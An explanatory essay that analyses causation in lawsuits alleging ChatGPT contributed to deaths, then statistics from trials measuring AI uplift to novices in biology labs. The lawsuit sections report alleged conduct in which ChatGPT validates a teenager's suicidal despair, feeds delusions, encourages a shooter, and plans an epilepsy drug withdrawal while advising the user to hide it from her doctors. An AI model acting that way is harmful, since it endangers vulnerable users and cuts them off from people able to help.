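One possible baseline is Adam's life without ChatGPT. He would still have had his earlier suicidal thoughts, as well as search engines, online forums and other chatbots. If ChatGPT mainly gave him information, he could probably have found it elsewhere. But if he formed a relationship with it that gradually replaced his family and friends, a search engine would have been a poor substitute. The parents' claim is therefore much stronger if it rests on the relationship.

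A second comparison keeps ChatGPT but changes one reply, so that it encourages Adam to let his family find the sign he wanted to leave. That reply would have saved him only if he had left the sign, someone had noticed it in time, and their help had worked. None of these steps is certain, but the evidence for the first is unusually direct for a case of this kind, because Adam had written that he wanted to leave the sign and had explained why.

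The lawsuit focuses on missing safeguards, and the likely effect of adding one depends on which it is. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the family wants age checks, parental controls, and an automatic end to conversations about methods. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint also says that OpenAI could have flagged Adam's messages for human review. An alert to a parent would have brought in someone able to help. Ending the conversation would have stopped the harmful replies, but he might have opened another chatbot or felt more alone. OpenAI could cite those risks to defend its instruction to stay in the conversation, but they are a poor defence of what ChatGPT allegedly went on to write.

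The parents also claim that OpenAI failed to warn users. In that counterfactual, ChatGPT works as before, but the family knows of the danger. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, makes a similar argument in a later suit. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he says the conversations convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. He told The San Francisco Focal that the family had thought ChatGPT was safe, and that Mathias would not have touched it if he had known of a risk. Messages and witnesses could confirm what the family believed at the time. The claim about what Mathias would have done is a father's prediction, made after the fact, and many teenagers ignore warnings.

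### Prior conditions and the substantial-factor test

Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is anything a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, even if it was not the only cause. The judge usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, except in cases like the two fires. The state's Supreme Court observed in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997) that the substantial-factor test generally gives the same results as the but-for test.

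Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not by themselves defeat his parents' claim, because both the thoughts and the conversations with ChatGPT could be substantial factors in his death. OpenAI would win on factual causation if the jury thought he would have died in much the same way, at much the same time, without its wrongdoing. If he would otherwise have died years later, the conversations hastened his death, and courts generally treat hastening a death as causing it.

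Adam's parents have good statistical grounds for denying that his death was inevitable. Most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide, and in follow-up studies, roughly nine in ten people who survived an attempt did not later die by suicide. These figures cover people in very different situations, so they cannot establish what would have happened to Adam, but they show that a history of suicidal thoughts is much weaker evidence that a death was inevitable than it may seem.

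OpenAI could also be liable for harm to a vulnerable teenager even if ChatGPT would not have endangered a less troubled one, because a defendant has to take victims as they are. Evidence about Adam's history can help both sides. It makes his death without ChatGPT seem more likely, but it also makes the danger more foreseeable, because OpenAI knows about that history from what he told ChatGPT.

Plaintiffs may try to use another idea from *Rutherford*. People with cancer from asbestos often cannot prove whose fibres caused it, so the court let them prove instead that a defendant's product had added substantially to their total exposure and hence to their risk. A family could argue by analogy that thousands of messages raised the risk of suicide, even if nobody can identify the decisive one. But decades of evidence linked the amount of asbestos a person inhaled to the risk of cancer. No comparable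 measure exists for conversations with a chatbot, and the same reply might comfort one person and harm another.

### When suicide is a superseding cause

The leading California case on suicide as a superseding cause is *Tate v. Canonica*, which a state appeals court decided in 1960. Under its rule, a negligent defendant is not liable if the victim understood what suicide meant and could have chosen otherwise, but can be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, the family does not have to prove such an impulse, only that the defendant's wrong was a substantial factor in the suicide.

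This rule is difficult for the Raines. Adam planned his death over weeks, which OpenAI could present as evidence of control. His parents could answer that a 16-year-old in severe distress, whose main confidant kept validating his despair, had much less control than the planning suggests. The intentional branch of the rule does not obviously help them either. They allege that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT emotionally engaging, which is different from intending to make users suffer.

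According to Reason (2026), families in four of the first eight coordinated suits allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and in one of those suits they also allege manslaughter. *Raine* is not among the four. Proving that OpenAI broke such a law would help to show that it acted wrongfully, but the families would still have to prove that the breach caused the deaths. They would also need to explain how a company "deliberately" encourages someone through replies that no employee wrote or read.

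Suicide does not count as a superseding cause when the defendant had a duty to prevent it, so hospitals and jails can be liable if they fail to protect a person in their care. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend this duty to pastors who had counselled a young man before his suicide. OpenAI can argue that the maker of a chatbot has even less of a duty than a pastor.

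That argument works best against claims about omissions, such as failing to end a conversation or alert a parent. It is weaker against claims about what ChatGPT wrote, because a company that creates a danger has a duty of care that a bystander lacks. The Restatement's limit on liability also favours the parents, because suicide is the risk that makes weak self-harm safeguards careless, so Adam's death is hard to describe as an unrelated accident. The parents can also argue that his death was not a superseding cause because ChatGPT supplied the motive, although OpenAI's evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts suggests the motive had another source.

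### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot caused a death. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to a trial. It concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Lawyers for Setzer's mother at the Tech Justice Law Project emphasise that the ruling also kept the company's founders and Google in the case. Google had allegedly given Character.AI significant help while knowing of the dangers.

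At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers whether they would justify a claim. Conway therefore did not have to decide what would have happened to Sewell without the chatbot. No jury decided this either, because the parties settled in January 2026.

The California cases are at an early stage. At the end of January 2026, a judge coordinated 13 of them, including *Raine*, to deal with shared evidence and legal questions (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In July, Swift reported that lawyers expected at least 50 suits and that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Coordination can settle whether ChatGPT's design was generally defective, but each family will still need to prove what ChatGPT did in their own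 case.

The lawsuits share the question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, under which they do not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Ayanian considers it unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models, and expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to be decided on causation. Strict liability also requires causation, because a family must prove that the product's defect contributed to the death. OpenAI could also win without any ruling on causation. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports the company's argument that the Raines' claims are blocked by Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others.

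State governments may be able to avoid most of these difficulties, because a state that sues a company for misleading the public can usually win penalties without proving that any particular person would otherwise have lived. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. In the October suits, the attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice as examples of harm.

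### Other deaths, other counterfactuals

In several other cases, the alleged path from ChatGPT to a death is quite different from the one in *Raine*.

| Case | What the counterfactual changes | What else must then go differently |
|---|---|---|
| Soelberg killings, Connecticut | ChatGPT challenges a man's delusions and does not add to them | He no longer sees his mother as a threat |
| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT does not give the alleged encouragement | The gunman abandons or changes his plan |
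| Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada | OpenAI reports a user to the police | The police act, and the effect lasts for eight months |
| Bowen Wan's death from epilepsy | ChatGPT refuses to plan a reduction in her medication | She keeps taking it, or reduces it safely with a doctor, and survives |

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court and his sued in federal court. His estate alleges that ChatGPT led him into a delusional world "flooded with conspiracies against him", as quoted by Courthouse News.

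OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because it overlapped with the mother's. He refused in April 2026. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* summarises his reason as "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal claims. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the issue was whether the two cases could proceed side by side. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

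The two estates rely on much the same conversations but face different legal obstacles. The possible superseding cause of Adams's death is a crime by another person, while for Soelberg's death it is his own suicide. Evidence that Soelberg was severely delusional would weaken both defences, because only the free act of a responsible person breaks the legal link. But it could also help OpenAI on factual causation, since a man that ill might have become violent without a chatbot.

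The most informative evidence would show whether Soelberg or ChatGPT first raised the suspicion about his mother. If Soelberg's belief about her was already fully formed and ChatGPT merely agreed, he might have killed her anyway. If ChatGPT raised the suspicion first, the estates would have a much stronger case.

**Florida State University.** A gunman killed two people at the university in April 2025. A woman has since sued OpenAI in Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, its arguments include that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting.

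Both arguments work better against a claim about a missing warning than against one about encouragement. OpenAI could not have warned anyone about a plan it did not know of, but it could have designed ChatGPT not to encourage violence by any user without knowing about this particular user. The plaintiff's harder problem on the encouragement claim is finding evidence that ChatGPT's replies changed whether, when or how he attacked, since people have planned shootings without chatbots.

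An intentional killing is also the kind of act most likely to count as a superseding cause, but courts make exceptions for acts the defendant provoked. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced each other to the next stop and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because its contest had foreseeably encouraged reckless driving. The decision shows that a company can be liable for what its words lead other people to do, but it does not bind a court applying Florida law, and racing to win a prize is far less culpable than murder.

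In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over messages about gun violence. Its staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat. Families have since sued OpenAI for not alerting the police.

OpenAI cannot easily say, as it does in Florida, that it knew of no danger, but the families still have to show that it had a duty to report. The best-known precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company is not a therapist, and the messages may not have identified a victim. But people reviewing the account for OpenAI recognised a possible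 danger, so the company knew more than most companies know about their customers.

*Tarasoff* also illustrates the problem with causation. The therapist told the campus police about the patient, and they briefly detained him, found him rational and released him. About two months later he killed Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. A report to the police in Tumbler Ridge might have had as little effect, because they had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns from it and later returned them.

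That history could equally have made the police take a new report more seriously. OpenAI's messages would also have shown them the shooter's specific interest in gun violence, and perhaps justified another search or an urgent psychiatric assessment. The families would need evidence of how the local police normally handled such reports, and of what they could legally have done with this one. The effect of a single visit could also have worn off during the eight-month gap. Banning the account had little lasting effect because the shooter opened another.

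The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death has the clearest physical mechanism. Wan, a software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI in October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the complaint says she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that the cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and that doctors considered the reduction unsafe and likely to trigger seizures.

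Wan was not trying to die, so OpenAI cannot argue that a suicide broke the legal link. She followed the advice she was given, which is the risk that bad medical advice creates. General causation should also be fairly easy to prove, because doctors know that stopping a drug like lamotrigine can bring on seizures and that uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of sudden death.

Specific causation still has two parts. The first is whether she would have survived if she had kept taking the drug. Sudden unexpected death kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, and a higher share of those with severe epilepsy. Some of the people who die were taking their medication. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping the drug tripled her risk. If the drug never causes such deaths and the comparison between stopping and continuing is fair, the probability that she would have survived if she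 had kept taking it is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds.

The second part is whether she would have kept taking it, or reduced it safely, without ChatGPT's advice. For her parents to meet the more-likely-than-not standard, the product of the two probabilities must exceed one half. If the risk tripled, the second probability would have to be above 75%. If it rose tenfold, the first probability would be 90%, and the second would only have to be above about 56%. So if the medical evidence shows a larger increase in risk, her parents need less proof of what she would have done without the advice.

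Her messages may largely prove it. She sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times, so they should show whether she had already decided to stop the drug or ChatGPT proposed it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that her parents also allege ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors. If so, it helped keep the people most likely to have stopped her from finding out. OpenAI could point out that some patients stop taking medication without encouragement, and that loneliness and the loss of her job may have affected her decisions.

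### Evidence that could settle specific causation

The court in *Raine* could start with the full chat logs. Both sides have published selected passages, and OpenAI, which says the family's extracts need more context, has given the court a fuller set under seal. From the logs, the court could learn whether ChatGPT's referrals came at the most dangerous moments or mostly in milder conversations, and whether Adam's plans became more definite before or after particular replies. The logs don't cover what he did elsewhere, so the court would also need his searches, his messages to friends and any conversations with other chatbots.

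OpenAI's account of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts currently rests on what he told ChatGPT, and a teenager might exaggerate his history to a chatbot or hide it from everyone else. Medical records, school records and diaries from before September 2024, along with testimony from friends, could show how severe the thoughts were and whether he had ever acted on them. If the thoughts were stable for several years and he then declined rapidly during his heaviest use of ChatGPT, that would support his parents, whereas a decline that began before he confided in it would support OpenAI.

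Psychiatrists can combine such material in a psychological autopsy, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. The method is good at finding warning signs and risk factors but less reliable for ranking them, because everyone interviewed already knows about the death and many now blame ChatGPT. Each side's expert could reach a different conclusion from the same interviews.

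Engineers could also feed Adam's messages to GPT-4o with the stricter instructions from before May 2024 and record the replies. This would show fairly well how ChatGPT would have responded to the first few messages. After that the experiment loses its value, because Adam would have answered a refusal differently, and nobody knows what he would have written.

OpenAI's data on other users might be more useful. The February 2025 change presumably affected everyone at about the same time. If self-harm messages from similar teenagers rose sharply in the following weeks, that would be evidence that the change could cause what happened to Adam (general causation), though it would not show how many suicides the change caused, if any. If the other teenagers' messages did not change, his tenfold increase probably had another explanation.

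## A laboratory trial of biological uplift

In the lawsuits over ChatGPT, nobody can observe how the person would have fared without the chatbot. An experiment can instead compare two groups of people who differ only in whether they have AI. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran such an experiment to test whether a chatbot could teach an untrained person the laboratory skills needed to make a virus, a danger that worries both AI companies and governments.

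By then, language models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and employs one of the trial's senior authors. But those tests did not measure whether a beginner using such a model could do the laboratory work.

### How the trial worked

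*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Staff first gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

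Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Staff told participants the goals but not the methods, and participants could try as often as they liked. The three middle tasks formed a "core" sequence, modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

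The baseline was a person working alone with the internet as it was before chatbots. For the internet group, the network blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and they could not email or message anyone for help. Four of the 76 admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

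Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two couriers who had no part in the judging collected the samples, and staff shuffled the samples from both groups together before testing them. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial and a full analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. They made some changes, such as lowering the standard for virus production after the trial to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour one side.

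### What random assignment adds

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in unmeasured traits such as patience or steady hands. The internet group's success rate therefore estimates how the AI group would have done without AI. Editors of incident databases have to imagine this counterfactual, and the experts in the Key Largo case could only argue about it. Tesla's crash statistics do not provide it either, because drivers chose where to use Autopilot.

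A trial cannot show which individuals needed the AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If those were the exact long-run rates, the probability of necessity, meaning the chance that a participant who succeeded with AI had needed it, would be between (68.8 − 55.3) / 68.8, or 20%, and (100 − 55.3) / 68.8, or 65%. Narrowing that range for a particular participant would require looking at their notebook and chat logs.

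### The results

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. It does not mean there is a 76% probability that AI made no difference.

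The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for the higher chance of a false positive. A simple correction multiplies the P value by four, to 0.10, so this is only weak evidence of an effect.

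AI seems to have helped people get started. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a lead early in a task tends to carry through.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible effects and a probability for each. The model treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so the plentiful data on growing cells also inform the estimates for tasks that few people completed. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill. AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by an estimated 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical task of this kind, the estimate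 was 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

The raw ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, so the model's higher figure comes from the tasks in which more people succeeded. Borrowing evidence from other tasks is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree on all of them, but less so if it helps people grow cells and misleads them about DNA.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

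The researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, and they recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Only nine people finished in total, far fewer than planned, so the trial could have missed even a much larger relative effect.

Suppose that five people in the internet group finish, as they did. By the trial's own statistical test, 12 finishers in the AI group would not have been enough for significance (P = 0.064), but 13 would (P = 0.041). That is 16.9% of the group, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. The same test gives the chance that a trial of this size would detect various true effects, a quantity called its statistical power:

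| True completion rate with AI, if 6.6% finish without it | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 13.2% (double) | 29% |
| 19.7% (triple) | 73% |
| 26.3% (quadruple) | 94% |

If AI had doubled the completion rate, the trial would have missed the effect about 70% of the time. Hong and colleagues estimate slightly higher power, at 36% for a doubling of the odds and 73% for a tripling. A trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubled rate.

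The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI probably did not triple the completion rate, but it may have doubled or halved it. With only nine finishers, the trial does not prove that chatbots gave beginners no help.

### Wrong advice from the models

The AI group fell behind in only one of the five tasks, assembling DNA. A partial explanation comes from *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the group's chats and notebooks by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the AI group as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among the materials these participants requested. The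 reanalysis found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

| AI group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Started in the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 56 people had the right materials, and 12 of them (about 21%) succeeded at the hands-on part. In the new count, only 29 had the right materials, so the success rate was 41%. Lack of practical skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and bad advice was a larger one. The models often recommended the wrong pieces, even though this was a computer problem, where one would expect them to be especially useful.

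If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right approach and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The figure would probably have been lower, since people who chose the wrong pieces may also have been less careful at the bench. The internet group had to make the same choice. Bad advice explains why AI did not help more, but the advice made people worse off only if they would have chosen correctly without it.

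If the AI did mislead some of those people, the assumption that AI never prevents the outcome is false here, as it was for the prescribing tool that caught some overdoses and caused others. An average effect near zero could then include both people who succeeded because of AI and people who failed because of it.

Some participants may also have used the models poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment better than text does.

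### Two studies with larger effects

A small study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, seems to favour AI much more strongly. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without.

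With so few people, luck could easily explain the gap. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would land in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are a poor guide to how people would do alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal significance tests do not suit such studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would prefer detailed records of where people go wrong and how they use the AI. In an earlier version of the study, for example, ChatGPT's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the volunteers' equipment did not have. The reanalysis of the Active Site notebooks supports keeping such records, since it revealed an obstacle that did not show up in the success rates. But detailed records cannot replace numbers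 for anyone who needs to know the size of the effect, including the AI companies and US states that have written uplift into their safety rules.

The strongest evidence of uplift comes from work done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

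The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% is odds of about 0.05 and an accuracy of 17% is odds of about 0.2. Accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high with AI.

The study was also small. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 people typically did one programming task each. The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not show that the novices had become as capable as experts.

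| Study | People | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, core sequence | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Active Site, growing cells | 153 | 55% | 69% |
| Los Alamos, first attempt | 10 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 | about 5% | just over 17% |

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. On a written problem, the model can supply the whole answer, and models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. In a laboratory, a person still has to follow the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term for such studies because the word doesn't specify the design, the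 quantity measured or the direction of the effect.

The measured benefit of AI also depends on what participants have without it. In one long virology problem, everyone received the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared. The average score was 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. An omitted instruction and some model refusals also affected this problem. Still, the result makes sense if much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding the right information, which these participants already had.

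### One step or a whole chain

To cause harm with a virus, a person has to succeed at a series of steps, and failing at any one of them is enough to stop the attempt. The chance of completing the series is

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of passing a step for someone who has passed all the earlier ones. The following figures are invented, for a chain of five steps.

| Effect of AI | Chance at each step | Whole chain | Compared with no AI |
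|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 3.1% | – |
| Large help with one step | 95%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 5.9% | 1.9 times |
| Slight help with every step | 62.5% five times | 9.5% | 3.1 times |
| Large help with one step, bad advice at another | 95%, 25%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 3.0% | 0.95 times |

If one step becomes almost certain to succeed, the overall chance of success less than doubles, because the other four steps are as hard as before. Improving every step by a quarter triples the overall chance. A trial of a single step could easily miss an improvement that small, so trials of several steps could each give unimpressive results even if the combined effect were large. In the last row, one piece of bad advice cancels a large benefit, which may be roughly what happened in the Active Site trial.

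Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* uses the same multiplication to explain why so few people finished. But the overall success rates for the separate tasks cannot simply be multiplied, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the next. The paper also notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

Completion was concentrated in a few capable people, so the average participant may be a poor guide to who is dangerous. In the internet group, 14 people succeeded at the DNA task and nine produced the virus, which they could attempt only after growing cells. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, we would expect fewer than two people to complete both, but five did. In the AI group, we would expect about two, and four did.

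The trial also left out parts of a real chain. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. They received the DNA needed for the virus task, so they never had to build a virus from their own earlier work. Even the nine who finished had not shown that they could set up a laboratory and run a complete project. On the other hand, someone determined to do harm could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

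### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about whether beginners are the right people to test. Beginners are easier to recruit than trained biologists, and there are far more of them. If AI made even a small fraction of them capable, the number of potential attackers would rise sharply. But a beginner with AI may still be far from success, while a trained person may lack only one skill and may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

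Averaging results over beginners can hide an effect on a few capable people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people attempt a task, and 990 have no chance with or without AI. The other ten have relevant training, and AI raises their chance of success from 20% to 40%. The expected number of successes doubles from two to four, but the average success rate rises only from 0.2% to 0.4%. If a trial drew 77 people at random from this population for its AI group, that group would usually include at most one of the ten, and the trial would almost certainly miss the effect.

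Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped participants more at growing cells if they had, for instance, more biology experience or better scores on a reasoning test. They found no clear difference. However, everyone in the trial was nearly a beginner, so this result doesn't show how AI would affect a trained biologist's work.

AI help may add the most for people between novice and expert, who can do most of the work but would fail at one or two steps without it. An expert who already has a 90% chance of success has little to gain, and if that person later caused harm, the AI's help would probably not be a but-for cause.

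The evidence on experts comes mostly from written plans. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on planning tasks. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. METR wants researchers to start piloting laboratory trials with expert teams now. It expects these trials to be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work itself could be dangerous.

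### Newer models and the risk of an outbreak

The trial measured the effect of models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back, and that they handled poorly written questions better. Better models should therefore produce more uplift in a repeat of the trial, at least in assembling DNA, though they would not necessarily help as much with handling cells. Software that lets a model plan and use other tools could add to the effect.

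More recent studies have measured other things. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared access to an unreleased model with access to the internet, using 527 teams of non-experts split into three groups. The teams covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. If they were spread evenly, each group had about 44 teams per topic, fewer than either group in the Active Site trial. That can be enough to compare average scores, but it gives little power to detect a change in how often a rare success occurs.

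METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a different baseline, an older AI model. Participants in this pilot had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This design measures the marginal effect of a newer model on people who already have an older one, not the total effect of having AI. Biologists could use the same design, which may become more useful as it gets harder to find people who work without AI.

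METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and recommends running such trials about twice a year. These trials measure skill, so someone would still have to estimate how much skill affects the risk of an actual outbreak. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to make that estimate in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

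Before learning the results, the typical respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The virologists were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. Respondents also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results.

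Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI finished and only 5% of those without it did. The median outbreak estimate rose to 0.7%, so respondents associated a fivefold increase in laboratory success with roughly double the risk. This smaller increase in risk is consistent with a longer chain, since laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs, and some outbreaks would have nothing to do with AI. But these figures summarize opinions that varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

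After seeing the results, respondents expected only 7% of an AI group to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low if AI models' advice on DNA has improved as much as the reanalysis suggests. A repeat of the trial with current models would test the forecasts, but nobody appears to have published one.

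## Uplift thresholds in company policies and US state law

After a death or a crash, a court works out what would have happened without the AI. A company about to release a model faces the same question about possible future harms. The largest AI developers have written rules for this that each describe a dangerous capability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and commit the company to extra safeguards once a model has it. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish such rules and follow them.

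A trial like Active Site's estimates how much a model helps, but company policies and state laws have to define how much help is too much and what baseline to measure it against.

### How four companies word the test

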